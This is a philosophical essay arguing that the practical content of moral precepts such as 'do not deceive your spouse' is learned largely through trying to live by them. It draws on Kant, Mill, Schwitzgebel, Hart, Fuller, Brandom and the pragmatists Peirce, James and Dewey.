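# Why the practical content of a moral precept is known through living by it

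## What it means to know what a precept asks

A moral precept is a short general instruction about how to live or act, such as "keep your promises", "be kind" or "do not deceive your spouse". Philosophers have long disagreed about how a person learns what a precept requires in particular situations. Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave experience a large role, and the American pragmatist John Dewey (1859–1952) gave it a larger one. On this view, people find out what a precept requires mostly by acting on it many times and noticing what happens. Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), held that moral laws come from reason alone, and that experience only helps people to see where the laws apply and to bring themselves to obey them.

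Few people would reject the precept "be honest with the people close to you", but it is not always clear what it asks. If a friend is about to marry someone who, you think, will make her unhappy, and she has not asked for your opinion, does honesty require you to give it, or only not to lie if she asks? A husband had a brief affair twenty years ago and his wife has no idea. Is he deceiving her every day he stays silent, or may he leave the matter alone? A dying father asks whether his two sons have made up their quarrel. Must he be told that they have not? A woman asks her sister what she is doing on Saturday, and the true answer is that she will be at a surprise party for the woman. Almost everyone thinks the sister may lie, though the precept states no such exception.

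The practical content of a precept is what it asks of a person in actual situations, including its limits, its exceptions and its weight against other precepts. The friend's marriage raises a question about limits, because it is unclear how far honesty reaches beyond not lying. The party looks like an exception, a kind of case in which the precept does not hold. At the father's bedside the difficulty is weight, because honesty and kindness conflict. The old affair is hard partly because it is unclear whether the difficulty is one of limits, exceptions or weight.

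A trial of a precept means acting on it in real situations and attending to what follows. In *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, McGrath (2025) distinguishes "résumé experience", which is practice at an activity, such as the experience a babysitter lists on a job application, from "impressions", the perceptions and feelings that present the world as being a certain way. A trial is résumé experience that draws on impressions. McGrath allows that seeing how one's actions made people feel, and how one's undertakings turned out, can bear on moral knowledge, but she also notes that practice does not always improve judgment. If a man has told his family blunt truths for forty years without ever paying attention to how they react, hardly any of that practice counts as a trial.

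An action has two kinds of consequences, returns and reactions. Returns are what the world, including other people, does in response. If you tell your friend what you think of her fiancé, she may thank you, stop calling, or marry him and be happy. Reactions are how you feel about and value what you did and what came of it. You may feel relief, shame at your tone, or surprise at how little being right matters to you once you have lost her friendship. One can be good and the other bad, as when someone regrets an honest remark that did good.

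### Content, consequences and rightness

The husband with the old affair might be ignorant in three ways. He might not know whether honesty asks him to confess. He might be sure that it does but not know whether his marriage would survive. Or he might know the answer to both and doubt whether "be honest with the people close to you" is a good precept for anyone to live by. These are ignorance of the precept's content, its consequences and its rightness, and a person can resolve one without resolving the others.

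What some precepts ask of you depends on the consequences of your acts. What "be kind" asks depends on how the other person will take the gift or the remark, so if you cannot foresee that, you do not quite know how to be kind. Act utilitarianism, the view that one should always do whatever produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, is the extreme case. Schwitzgebel (2023) observes in *One Reason to Walk the Walk* that it arguably picks out one exact act on every occasion, and that arguably nobody can ever know which, because the consequences of any act run on for so long. "Do not lie" is very different, since people usually know whether a sentence is a lie before they say it. So learning about results will teach a person more about the content of some precepts than of others.

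The claim that people know a precept through living by it mainly concerns the precept's content and consequences. Philosophers dispute whether living by a precept can also show that it is right. Dewey thought that people test a value judgment by acting on it and seeing whether they value the results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*. Kant thought that no results could establish a duty. A reader can agree with Kant on this and still accept much of the claim about content.

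### Weak, strong and constitutive claims

The claim has three versions of differing strength, and arguments about it often go wrong because one side defends a weaker version while the other attacks a stronger one.

The weak claim is that trying to live by a precept is a good way, and often the best way, to learn its practical content. Aristotle noticed that young men become good geometers but that nobody expects to find practical wisdom in them. He explained that practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as universals, and that particulars become familiar only with time. More recently, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous (2017), said that people who want to understand an ethical view, especially a demanding one, do well to try living by it.

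The weak claim would be false if people who had lived by a precept for years judged new cases no better than equally thoughtful people who had only read and talked about it. It would also be false if practice mostly taught people to make excuses for themselves, which is a real possibility. "Better" judgment is hard to define without assuming the answer, but one could at least check whether experienced people regret fewer of their decisions and whether the people close to them trust them more.

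The strong claim is that nobody can know a precept's practical content without trial, their own or someone else's. Counting other people's trials leaves room for learning from a grandmother who has seen a great deal, but it also makes the claim harder to refute, since somebody has tried nearly every common precept. A clean refutation needs a situation that nobody has met before. For example, when home DNA tests first became cheap, some people discovered that a brother was a half-brother and that their parents had never mentioned it. The strong claim is false if a careful person could have correctly worked out, by reflection alone and before anyone had faced that discovery, what honesty required of the person holding the results.

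A simpler counterexample is a ban on torturing babies for fun, since nobody needs to try living by it to know what it requires. The strong claim therefore looks false if it covers every precept, and its defenders do better to restrict it to broad precepts whose limits are unclear, like the one about honesty.

Mill stands between the weak and the strong claims, because he thought argument can supply much of the understanding and personal experience supplies the part that argument cannot. In his view, most people first truly learn the meaning of familiar sayings about life when experience, usually painful, makes it real to them, and the full meaning of many truths stays out of reach until then. But he added that a person would have understood much more of the meaning beforehand, and felt it more deeply, if they had heard the saying "argued *pro* and *con* by people who did understand it".

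The constitutive claim is that a precept's content does not fully exist before people try to live by it, because applying the precept helps to make it. A couple might agree early on that neither will ask about, or volunteer, anything to do with former lovers. Ten years later the wife says nothing about a letter from an old boyfriend. In another marriage that silence might be a deception, but in hers it is not, because of how the two of them have lived. An opponent will say that the precept was always "do not mislead your spouse about what he or she expects to hear", and that the couple only changed the facts to which it applies. To refute the constitutive claim, the opponent would have to show that every new case already had an answer, which the first people to face it could have gotten wrong.

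The strong claim, which is about what people can know, is easy to confuse with the constitutive claim, which is about whether there is yet anything to know. Act utilitarianism, as Schwitzgebel describes it, has content whether or not anyone knows it, so a person could consistently accept the strong claim about some precept and deny the constitutive one.

### Three neighbouring views

None of the three claims implies that morality is only a matter of results. Someone who thinks lying is wrong whatever its consequences may still need practice to learn where tact ends and lying begins, and may learn it by noticing which silences leave a friend with a false belief. These results are evidence about what the precept covers, but they need not be the reason lying is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even Dewey, who gave great weight to consequences, declined to define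 the right as whatever promotes the good. He thought claims of right have an authority that the attractions of the good lack.

The claims are compatible with there being general moral truths. Some versions of moral particularism, a family of views opposed to giving principles a basic role in ethics, deny that there are any. Jonathan Dancy, its best-known defender, calls principles "at best crutches" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, and thinks a morally sensitive person would not need them. Someone who believes in learning by trial can still want principles and expect to adjust them. Väyrynen's *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* describes what is probably the common attitude, that principles such as the one against hurting people need refining to deal with exceptions like self-defence, but are close to correct ones. On that view, trial is one way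 to refine them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why acts are right or wrong, from guides, which help people choose. "Buy low and sell high" might be the standard of success on the stock market, but it doesn't help someone decide what to do with her savings. "Have a diversified portfolio" is a better guide. Precepts are guides, so even if one exceptionless standard lay behind all of them, people might still have to learn by trial how to use the precepts.

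The same entry describes Mark Lance and Margaret Little's proposal that lying is wrong under normal conditions, and that conditions stop being normal when, for instance, people are playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. The rule against lying then loses its point, rather than being overridden by a weightier duty. In the surprise party example, this general truth about lying allows the sister's fib about Saturday.

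A third, related idea is that ethics is a skill that can't be put into words. The philosopher John McDowell wrote that one knows what to do, on each occasion, by being a certain kind of person and not by applying universal principles, and Dancy once described the virtuous person's ability to see what matters as "contentless". O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism and particularism*, remarks that both those who rely on judgment alone and those who combine it with principles have found it difficult to say how judgment works.

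The claim about trial concerns how people gain their knowledge and leaves open what form it takes. Some of it may be hard to state, but much of it is easy to put into words, as when someone says "no lies, but presents and parties don't count". Aristotle advised people to listen to the sayings of the old and experienced even without proof, because experience "has given them an eye". He thought they had both a trained eye and sayings they could pass on.

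### The case that content comes first

The opposing view is that something other than trial fixes a precept's content, and that experience only supplies occasions for using it. Kant held the purest version of this view. He argued that the command not to lie holds for every rational being, so it cannot be grounded in human nature or the circumstances of the world. Someone with no experience of the world can work out what to do by asking whether she could will her maxim, the principle on which she means to act, as a law for everyone. Suppose she is short of money and considers making a promise she will not keep. If everyone in difficulty did so, nobody would believe promises, and her false promise could not work. She can therefore tell by reasoning alone that her maxim could not be a law for everyone. Kant also thought that everyone has a duty, grounded in reason, to be purely honest in friendship,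 though there may never yet have been an honest friend.

Religious versions replace reason with revelation. Mill complained that Christians revere the maxims of the New Testament as laws and then look to "Mr. A and B" to learn how far to obey them. A believer can fairly answer that a God who gave the precept also knew what it covered, and that commentary and clergy exist to pass that knowledge on. If so, the constitutive claim fails for revealed precepts. The weak claim could still be true of them, because a believer may need years of practice to understand what God meant by a command.

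Among present-day philosophers, the usual form of the view is what McGrath, in her book *Moral Knowledge*, calls generic rationalism. Phillips (2020), reviewing the book, quotes her definition, on which people know the core truths of morality a priori (independently of experience) and empirical evidence enters "only in the application of this core moral knowledge". In *Moral Experience*, Hutton (2022) sketches the procedure as working out the principles first, then observing the plain facts of a situation and bringing them under the relevant principle. Rationalists accept that people need experience to understand a precept. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology*, the experience needed to acquire concepts like "promise" or "spouse" does not count against a priori knowledge, so it is no objection that children learn these words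 by living among people.

How far this view conflicts with the weak claim depends on what "application" includes. Kant wrote that moral laws require a power of judgment "sharpened through experience", partly to distinguish the cases in which they apply. Much of what he set aside there as application is practical content. McGrath is conciliatory from the other side. On Phillips's account, she does not deny that people can know core moral truths from the armchair, and argues only that they can also know them through experience.

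The sharper disagreement is over whether the part known in advance is definite enough to act on. *A critique of a priori moral knowledge*, a thesis on four theories of this kind, argues that some of the supposedly a priori propositions are not determinate enough for their defenders' purposes, and that people can know some determinate ones only with empirical information. Phillips's own candidates for self-evidence, taken from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, raise the same worry. They are modest statements about reasons: an act's breaking a promise is a reason not to do it, and so is its causing pain.

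The sons at their father's bedside can accept both statements, and a third about lying, and still not know whether to tell him the truth, because such statements don't settle how much weight each reason has. Kant would have denied that the reasons need weighing. He held that a moral law is absolutely necessary and has no exceptions, so the sons may not lie, and by the same reasoning it is hard to see how the sister could be allowed to lie about Saturday. Most people who think of themselves as rationalists want to allow her that lie, so they must explain how anyone knows it is allowed.

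## Why the wording of a precept does not settle what to do

People may know that the sister can lie about Saturday because they have met many cases of honest and dishonest behaviour, and have learned from them what the short precept leaves out. Schwitzgebel defended a view like this in September 2023, in *One Reason to Walk the Walk*. He was asking whether professional ethicists should live by their own theories, but his reasoning applies to anyone who holds a precept. It goes roughly like this:

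1. The words of a short moral precept leave open most of what it asks.
2. Going through cases makes the precept specific.
3. A person who tries to live by a precept meets far more cases, and messier ones, than a person who only reflects on it.
4. So trying to live by a precept is the best tool people have for working out what it asks.

### Slogans and cases

Schwitzgebel takes some of his examples from signs in his neighbourhood. One line on them was "Love is love". A nineteenth-century visitor would take this for a tautology, and could not tell from the words that the householder wanted gay couples to have the same right to marry as straight ones. Once somebody explained that, the visitor might well disagree. Another line, "Kindness is everything", leaves open whether a teacher is being kind when she gives a weak student the C-minus he deserves instead of the A he wants, and whether you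 can kindly object when someone steps on your toe.

The wording of "All men are created equal" also leaves open what to do, on a larger scale. The American founders could all endorse the sentence while disagreeing about slavery. Even King George III could have accepted a narrow reading of it. Thomas Jefferson, who wrote it and owned slaves, would have rejected a fuller reading that demanded votes for everyone and the immediate abolition of slavery.

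Schwitzgebel uses Kant to show how cases fill in a principle. Kant looked down on casuistry, the study of ethics through cases. When he did take up cases, he concluded that you may not lie to a murderer who is hunting your friend, and that women who run away from abusive husbands should be sent back. His modern admirers keep the abstract formula but reach other verdicts. Schwitzgebel thinks they have turned a vague slogan into a definite position, but not the one Kant held. A Kantian can answer that Kant misapplied his own principle, but this answer assumes that the principle already had content for him to get wrong.

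Schwitzgebel supports the claim that living by a precept supplies more and messier cases by comparing two people who say "don't deceive your spouse". Kant never married, so he probably never worked through what the advice involves. A father-in-law who has been happily married for more than sixty years has had to find out which omissions amount to deception, how much frankness a marriage needs, and when something else matters more than honesty. Schwitzgebel adds that an ethicist might privately consider ten times as many cases as she publishes and still cover only a tiny fraction of those she would meet by following her principle.

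He offers no count, but he is plausibly right about the number of cases. The claim is more doubtful about their variety. Over sixty years a husband may have to decide several thousand times whether to praise his wife's cooking and never have to decide whether to confess an affair. A priest who has heard confessions for forty years, and who is also unmarried, has probably come across more kinds of deception between spouses than any one happy husband has. The priest is a counterexample to the idea that you must have lived by a precept yourself to know in detail what it requires, but not to the strong claim, which counts knowledge gained from other people's trials. But he hears mostly about failures, while the father-in-law also knows how a well-judged silence turns out ten years later.

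A more serious difficulty is that a precept may be specific and still mistaken. Imagine two men, each married for sixty years. One tells his son-in-law to hide nothing. The other has never mentioned the gambling debts he paid off in 1974, and thinks that a decent husband spares his wife such things. Both mean something definite by "don't deceive your spouse", and at least one of them is wrong about what honesty requires. Schwitzgebel remarks that the same words could mean many different things when different people say them. A long marriage is good evidence of what a man means by his precept and weaker evidence that he has understood honesty, especially as he has a motive to settle on a version that excuses him. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Immoral Moral Philosophers*, Schwitzgebel notices a similar motive among ethicists, who reason less freely when their own children's college fund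 is at stake.

### Why a longer precept does not help

Writing a precept out more fully can still leave it unclear what to do. "Do not deceive your spouse, except to arrange a pleasant surprise" allows a surprise party, but it does not settle whether a husband may secretly buy a house as a surprise. If he adds "provided that the surprise doesn't commit her to anything important", he still has to decide whether a puppy is an important commitment.

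In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant explained why adding rules for applying a rule has no natural end. He used the word "judgment" for the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. Any instructions for doing that would be further rules, and you would need judgment to apply them too. However many rules you add, at some point you must simply see that a case falls under a rule. Kant concluded that judgment is a talent "which can be practised only, and cannot be taught".

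Kant described a physician, a judge and a ruler who know many excellent rules, perhaps well enough to teach them, but still blunder when they apply them. Some lack natural judgment, and Kant thought that nothing could make up for that. In a footnote he called this lack stupidity and said it is common among the learned. Others have the talent but have not had enough training through examples and actual practice. He thought that examples sharpen judgment, but that they seldom fit a rule exactly, and that people who rely on them get used to treating rules as formulas and stop trying to understand them in general terms. He compared examples to a go-cart, the wheeled frame in which small children learned to walk.

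Kant made an exception for mathematics and for his own theory of the mind's most basic concepts, such as cause and substance, where he thought philosophy could specify in advance which cases a concept applies to. A precept about marriage is much more like the physician's rules, whose cases can't be specified in advance.

The regress is a good argument that no wording, however long, can settle what to do by itself. It gives less support to the claims that people learn what a precept requires by trying to live by it. If judgment is partly inborn, a perceptive person might judge correctly the first time, and practice would only make her more reliable. The regress also leaves it possible that each case has a right answer, which people with poor judgment fail to see.

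In *Pragmatic Ethics*, Hugh LaFollette adds that a complete list of moral instructions is out of reach because people's circumstances and aims change. Nobody has a complete procedure even for winning at chess, where the rules and the aim stay the same. A very thorough guide to marital honesty from 1950 would not have covered reading each other's text messages.

Ludwig Wittgenstein extended the doubt to rules as simple as "add 2". In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) he imagined a pupil who writes out the series correctly as far as 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. The teacher can explain again, but the pupil may take that oddly too. The resulting paradox, in Wittgenstein's words, is that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", since any course of action fits the rule on some interpretation.

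Wittgenstein thought the paradox came from a misunderstanding. It arises only if grasping a rule always means interpreting it, and he held that people mostly show their grasp directly, in what they call obeying the rule or going against it in particular cases. He also held that thinking you are obeying a rule is different from obeying it. Philosophers still disagree about what to conclude from this, and Glüer and Wikforss (2009), in *Es braucht die Regel nicht*, call the matter "far from settled".

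Wittgenstein's puzzle seems to show that a precept needs some standard apart from one person's opinion of what it means. A husband who decides that "deceive" covers only spoken lies does not become honest by doing so. The way other people use the word is an obvious candidate for the standard. But the puzzle is weak support for learning morality by trial, because it applies equally to adding 2, and hardly any pupils go wrong when they reach 1000. Honesty is difficult for the more ordinary reason that competent people disagree about many cases.

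In a 1957 lecture at Harvard, published as *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart thought that general words must have a core of standard cases about which there is no doubt, or people could not use them to communicate. He called the doubtful cases around this core the penumbra. "Do not deceive your spouse" has the same structure. Inventing a business trip to hide an affair is in the core, and staying silent about a letter from an old boyfriend is in the penumbra.

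Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the core was less settled than Hart supposed. He imagined a group of patriots who wanted to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Nobody doubts that a truck is a vehicle, yet it is odd to think the rule was meant to keep out a monument. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, explains that Fuller took Hart to mean that the ordinary meaning of single words fixes the core, and offered the truck as a counterexample.

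The surprise party is a moral version of the truck case. The sister's story about Saturday is a lie by any ordinary definition, so it falls in the core of "do not lie", but most people allow it. One could say that she breaks the precept and is justified in doing so, just as one could say that the truck breaks the rule and the town should make an exception. Either way, she needs to know something that is not in the wording of the precept.

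A stock of earlier cases is not enough either. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020*, a set of course notes, describes a judge who notices that every past case about vehicles in the park involved something with four wheels that is normally used on land and can carry a person. If he makes those features his test, helicopters may land in the park and wheelchairs may not enter it. Similarly, a couple whose worst quarrels about honesty all happened to be about money might conclude that honesty in marriage is about money. So going through cases makes a precept specific only for someone who can tell which features matter, and Schwitzgebel's argument assumes that ability.

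### Brandom on judges and precedents

The discussion so far is compatible with a precept having a definite content that people discover bit by bit. Schwitzgebel mostly writes as if this were so, and says that ordinary mortals "discover the substance of their principles" by trying to live them out. The American philosopher Robert Brandom gives reasons to think that people also make some of that substance. In *Quelques thèmes pragmatistes dans l'idéalisme de Hegel* (2000), he discusses a thesis he finds in Hegel, that concepts have only the content their use gives them. The constitutive claim about precepts applies this thesis to morality.

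*Inferential Authority in Practical Reasoning* (Canale 2025) explains "content" using Brandom's example "Bank employees are obliged to wear neckties". If a man accepts this sentence and says that he is a bank employee on his way to work, other people may hold him to wearing a tie, and may object if he sets off in a clown costume. The content of the sentence is what people may infer from it and hold one another to. In the same way, the content of a wife's promise not to deceive her husband is whatever he and others may hold her to because she made it. On this view, if nobody has ever treated the promise as covering, or as not covering, a letter from an old boyfriend, that part of its content does not exist yet.

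Brandom's model for how a rule's content comes to exist is the common law, in which judges decide cases by looking to precedents. On Canale's account of the model, a judge chooses which earlier cases to follow and which of their features matter, then gives a ruling with reasons. She is trying to find the rule earlier judges were following, and her written reasons present it as having been there all along. But her ruling also makes some future applications of the rule correct, because she has treated them as correct and later judges must take account of what she did.

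Suppose a couple has agreed not to discuss former lovers. The wife gets a letter from one of hers that asks nothing of her, and she doesn't mention it. When her husband finds it in a drawer, he shrugs. A year later the same man writes that he is dying and would like to see her. The first letter sets a precedent for saying nothing if what mattered was that a former lover wrote it, but not if what mattered was that it asked nothing of her. Suppose she goes without telling her husband, he finds out and is hurt, and she comes to agree that she should have told him. They have then settled a question that neither had thought about, and both will probably feel that this was always the understanding.

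The obvious objection is that a judge can be wrong about what a rule already meant, which is hard to explain if treating an application as correct makes it correct. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), Chief Justice Roger Taney of the US Supreme Court wrote that the men who wrote the Declaration of Independence had not meant to include enslaved Africans or their descendants in "all men are created equal". Abraham Lincoln answered that they had meant to include everyone. He thought Taney had misread the words, and was not proposing a new use for them. Canale makes the same point with the concept of a witch. A whole village may agree that a woman with certain characteristics is a witch, but the inference is still a bad one.

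Brandom does leave room for mistakes. He holds that how things are can always differ from how someone takes them to be, and that later speakers can use new knowledge to correct earlier ones. Judges who reject Taney's reading can say that the wider reading was implicit from the start, so on their account Taney was already wrong in 1857. But then whether he was wrong in 1857 seems to depend on what people did afterwards. Lincoln thought Taney was wrong whoever prevailed, and I suspect most readers agree with Lincoln.

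Canale objects that the model works for courts because of features that other settings lack. Legal norms, which the judge usually did not make, establish who may decide a case, which reasons count and when the matter is closed. Even a mistaken ruling is binding until another court overturns it. A marriage has no such arrangements. The husband who shrugged at the letter may bring it up in a quarrel three years later, and nobody has the authority to declare the matter closed. Canale concludes that Brandom has not explained how content becomes definite outside institutions like the law.

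This criticism of the courtroom comparison is fair, but it does not refute the constitutive claim. Spouses have an authority that judges lack, because they can make and change the understanding between them, so it is natural to say that they decided whether old letters count. That description is much less natural when the precept protects someone outside the agreement. If the same couple have hidden from their grown son that he was adopted, and have treated this for thirty years as compatible with honesty, their practice has not made it compatible. The constitutive claim is plausible for the part of a precept's content that depends on an understanding among the people it concerns, and doubtful for the rest.

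### Whether thought experiments could supply the cases

A careful thinker could try to make up for a shortage of cases by imagining them beforehand. Schwitzgebel concedes that imagination can help, since a good novel, or a set of stories about Confucius or Jesus, may give readers a feel for a way of life that no slogan conveys. But he argues that the cases people invent for themselves are few and "simplistic compared to the messiness of daily life". LaFollette agrees that novels and discussion lack the texture of real decisions, but thinks they prepare people to notice things they would overlook in a hurry.

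Simple cases are useful, however. A philosopher thinking about an old affair can change only whether the wife suspects and see whether the verdict changes, but the husband can't make that comparison in his own marriage. The sons at the deathbed will face their question only once, so they would do well to have thought about it in advance.

It is hard to guess in advance which questions will come up. If an engaged woman listed the questions about honesty she expected to face in her marriage, she would probably include affairs and money. She might not think of whether to tell her husband that his new friends find him dull, or whether to correct him in front of guests when he exaggerates a story. Most people can form a sensible opinion about both questions as soon as they hear them, without having lived through either situation. Living by the precept therefore seems to help mainly by supplying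 the questions. One could measure this advantage by asking couples for such lists before the wedding and comparing them with the questions that had come up ten years later. But the advantage supports only the weak claim, because reflection may be able to deal with a case once somebody has described it.

### Exact principles that nobody can follow

Act utilitarianism seems to be a counterexample to the idea that a short precept leaves its content open, because it holds that there is one right act, even if nobody can identify it. Schwitzgebel accepts that the view has exact content in a sense, but says this is not the kind of content he means. Someone who wants to live as a utilitarian needs estimates, guesses and narrower policies, and different utilitarians will choose different ones. One might take a job in Silicon Valley and invest the salary to buy mosquito nets for a whole continent someday.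 Another might leave at once to give medical aid to the poor. They would also have to decide whether to eat dessert, whether to pay for their children's college, and whether to give away a kidney. For Schwitzgebel, the practical substance of the view lies in decisions like these.

The reply is right about what people can use, but it depends partly on how "content" is defined. The investor and the medical volunteer think they disagree about which life produces more pleasure and less pain. If the principle's content were just the policies each had adopted, they would be following different principles and would have nothing to argue about. Their policies are better described as guesses at an exact content that neither of them knows. Similarly, every chess position has at least one best move, but in most positions nobody can prove which move it is. "Play the best move" is therefore a definite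 instruction, but it does not help a player, who needs rougher advice such as "get your king to safety early".

Act utilitarianism is also an awkward case for the strong claim, since trying to live by it does not reveal exactly what it requires either. The volunteer can see some of what her work achieves, but she never sees what would have happened if she had gone to Silicon Valley. A husband trying not to deceive his wife can learn from his mistakes more easily, because if she discovers one, she will probably tell him.

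## The pragmatist account of learning by trying

A husband who learns what honesty requires by noticing what goes wrong in his marriage is doing what the American pragmatists thought all inquirers do. Pragmatism began in the 1870s, and its leading figures were the scientist and logician Charles Sanders Peirce, the psychologist William James, and Dewey. They disagreed about much, but they all connected an idea's meaning with what happens when people act on it.

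### Peirce's maxim

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce distinguished three grades of clearness. A person has the first when she uses an idea easily, and the second when she can define it. Peirce thought that analysing definitions puts beliefs in order but never teaches anyone anything new. To reach the third grade, she considers which effects with conceivable practical bearings she takes the thing to have. Her idea of those effects is her whole idea of the thing. His simplest example is hardness. To call a thing hard is to say only that many other substances will not scratch it.

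Most people have the first grade of clearness about honesty and could reach the second. To have the third, they would need to know what they would do in particular cases and what they would expect to follow. Peirce held that a belief is a habit of action, and that the identity of a habit depends on how it would lead someone to act, even in very improbable circumstances. Suppose two women both say "don't deceive your husband", but only one would tell her husband that his late father had meant to disinherit him. They hold different precepts, even if neither husband's father ever considered disinheriting his son. If a man who says "no secrets" and a man who says "no lies" would act alike in every possible case, they hold the same precept and disagree only about words.

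This fits Schwitzgebel's point that a slogan has little content apart from cases, but it supports learning by trial less than one might expect. The effects in the maxim are those a person conceives, and she can conceive of effects without acting. Kant could have made "don't deceive your spouse" much clearer to himself by asking what he would do in fifty imaginary marriages. How much this would have helped him depends on how well people can foresee their own conduct and its results, which the maxim does not address. Peirce, who distrusted attempts to reform morals by theory, also warned that ideas can be very clear without being true, so the man who tells his son-in-law to hide nothing may know exactly what he means and still be wrong.

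Peirce also discussed an example that bears on the constitutive claim. He imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and he asked whether it was hard. In 1878 he answered that calling it soft would be awkward but not false. In 1905 he took this back and said that the diamond really would have resisted scratching, whether or not anyone tried. One can similarly ask whether a couple's agreement not to discuss former lovers covered letters from them, if no former lover ever writes. On Peirce's first answer, there is no fact about this, while on his second, there is a fact about what the couple would have accepted, though nobody will ever know it. The second answer is clearly better for diamonds, since they all have much the same structure and people have tested plenty of them, but it is less clearly better for couples, who might have gone either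 way.

### James on moral experiments

James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), argued that nobody can complete an ethical philosophy in advance. In his view ethics is like physics, and nothing in it is finally settled while there are still people to come whose experience might count. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Things are good or bad only because some conscious being feels them to be so.
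2. So every demand that anyone makes creates some obligation to satisfy it.
3. People's demands conflict, and the world has no room for all of them.
4. So the best act is the one that leaves the least dissatisfaction overall.
5. Nobody can be certain beforehand which act that is, so people have to find out by trying.

Many philosophers would reject the first two steps, but the last does not depend on them. Anyone who thinks that other people's dissatisfaction matters at all has some reason to find out how much of it an act causes. James thought this was hard to predict because each decision in a real dilemma satisfies and disappoints a combination of ideals that has no precedent. A philosopher facing such a dilemma is no better off than anyone else, but if he makes a serious error, he will soon learn of it from "the cries of the wounded."

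James was thinking mostly of whole societies. He described the socialists, free-lovers, prohibitionists and anti-vivisectionists of his day, and the conservatives who opposed them, as taking part in an experiment, to be judged afterwards by how much outcry or appeasement it had produced. He found the record so far encouraging, since slavery, polygamy and judicial torture had slowly given way to complaints. He took the remaining laws and customs to have survived a very thorough test, so he advised philosophers to presume in favour of custom. Anyone might still break an established rule in the hope of something better, if he was ready to stake his life and character on it. James did not mention that a husband who experiments with honesty also stakes some of his wife's life.

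Complaints are good evidence when the people harmed know about the harm and can make themselves heard. Enslaved people had reason to complain for centuries before their complaints ended slavery. Deception is an especially awkward case, because a wife who never finds out about an affair doesn't complain about it. A well-kept secret would therefore seem to do better on this test than a confession. The natural reply is to count the complaint she would make if she knew, but then the husband has to imagine that complaint, and the experiment was meant to make imagining it unnecessary.

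James did not think that all moral knowledge comes from results. He asked his audience to imagine that millions of people could be permanently happy on condition that one lost soul, far away, led a life of lonely torture. He thought we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept the bargain, and he didn't suggest that anyone needed to try it first.

### Dewey on trying and undergoing

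Dewey went into much more detail about how one person learns from an action. In *Experience and Thinking*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he wrote that experience combines trying something with undergoing the consequences. A child who sticks his finger into a flame has an experience in Dewey's sense only when he connects the movement with the pain, so that from then on putting a finger in a flame means a burn. Activity teaches nothing without this connection, and neither do pleasures and pains that a person cannot trace to anything he did. The man who has told his family blunt truths for forty years without attending to their reactions has therefore had little experience in this sense. This is not the ordinary use of the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to John Dewey* quotes a draft from 1951 in which Dewey, tired of being misunderstood, wished he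 could replace "experience" with "culture".

He concluded from this that "an ounce of experience is better than a ton of theory", because nobody can definitely grasp a theory apart from experience, even as a theory, and it tends to turn into a set of catchwords. Taken literally, this is probably too strong, since a person who has never been burned can understand a warning about fire if she has been hurt in other ways.

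But *Experience and Thinking*, like the strong claim, also allows people to learn from trials that are not their own. Dewey, writing during the First World War, said that a thoughtful onlooker in a neutral country could guess at the next moves and watch whether they happened. If the onlooker does not commit himself to a guess beforehand, his later "I told you so" contains a good deal of self-deception. Someone can learn about honesty from her friends' marriages in the same way, provided she guesses before she hears how things turned out.

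Dewey also answered an old Greek puzzle about learning, which applies to precepts too. If a husband already knows what honesty requires of him, he doesn't need to try living by it. If he doesn't know, it is hard to see how he could recognise the answer when he found it. Dewey replied that people usually start somewhere in between, with a guess. A husband may suspect that honesty does not require him to report a harmless flirtation. If he acts on this, the difficulty either clears up or gets worse, and if it gets worse he knows that he was still ignorant. This explains how a trial can start, but it is less helpful about how he can tell that the difficulty has cleared up, because his wife may think it hasn't.

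### Principles as hypotheses

In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), Dewey applied the same idea to morality. "Principles exist as hypotheses with which to experiment", he wrote, and people arrive at them by generalising from how earlier judgments worked out in practice. He compared principles to rulers, which people developed while comparing things and kept because they made further comparisons easier. This was his reply to the objection that people need a fixed measure to choose rationally between competing goods, just as they need a ruler to compare lengths. Like a ruler, a principle is a tool that people improve by noticing how it works.

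Dewey also thought that each situation calling for deliberation is new, and his critics said that this made general principles pointless and led to anarchy. He replied that we need principles because situations are new, and that habit is enough when nothing is new. A man who has praised his wife's cooking several thousand times doesn't need a principle to do it again, but a woman whose old boyfriend writes to say that he is dying does, because it directs her attention to how his letter resembles the earlier one and how it differs.

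He thought that people who believe in fixed principles ought to admire casuistry, which they usually despise. Fixed rules are of little use unless people can work out what they require in individual cases, which is what casuistry tries to do. This seems a fair criticism of Kant's attitude, though Kant could reply that he objected to casuists who bend the rules.

### Value judgments as predictions

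For Dewey, judging something to be good is a kind of prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on his ethics, such a judgment means that if someone acted in a certain way, certain consequences would follow, and people would value them. The entry roughly summarizes this as "try it, you'll like it".

This prediction has two parts, and either can be false while the other is true. Suppose a woman thinks it would be good to tell her brother that his drinking frightens her. She expects that he will drink less and that she will be glad she spoke. If he gets furious and drinks more, she was wrong about the results. If he cuts down but she discovers that she hates being the person who counts his glasses, she was wrong about her reaction. She will miss this second mistake if she looks only at whether he drinks less.

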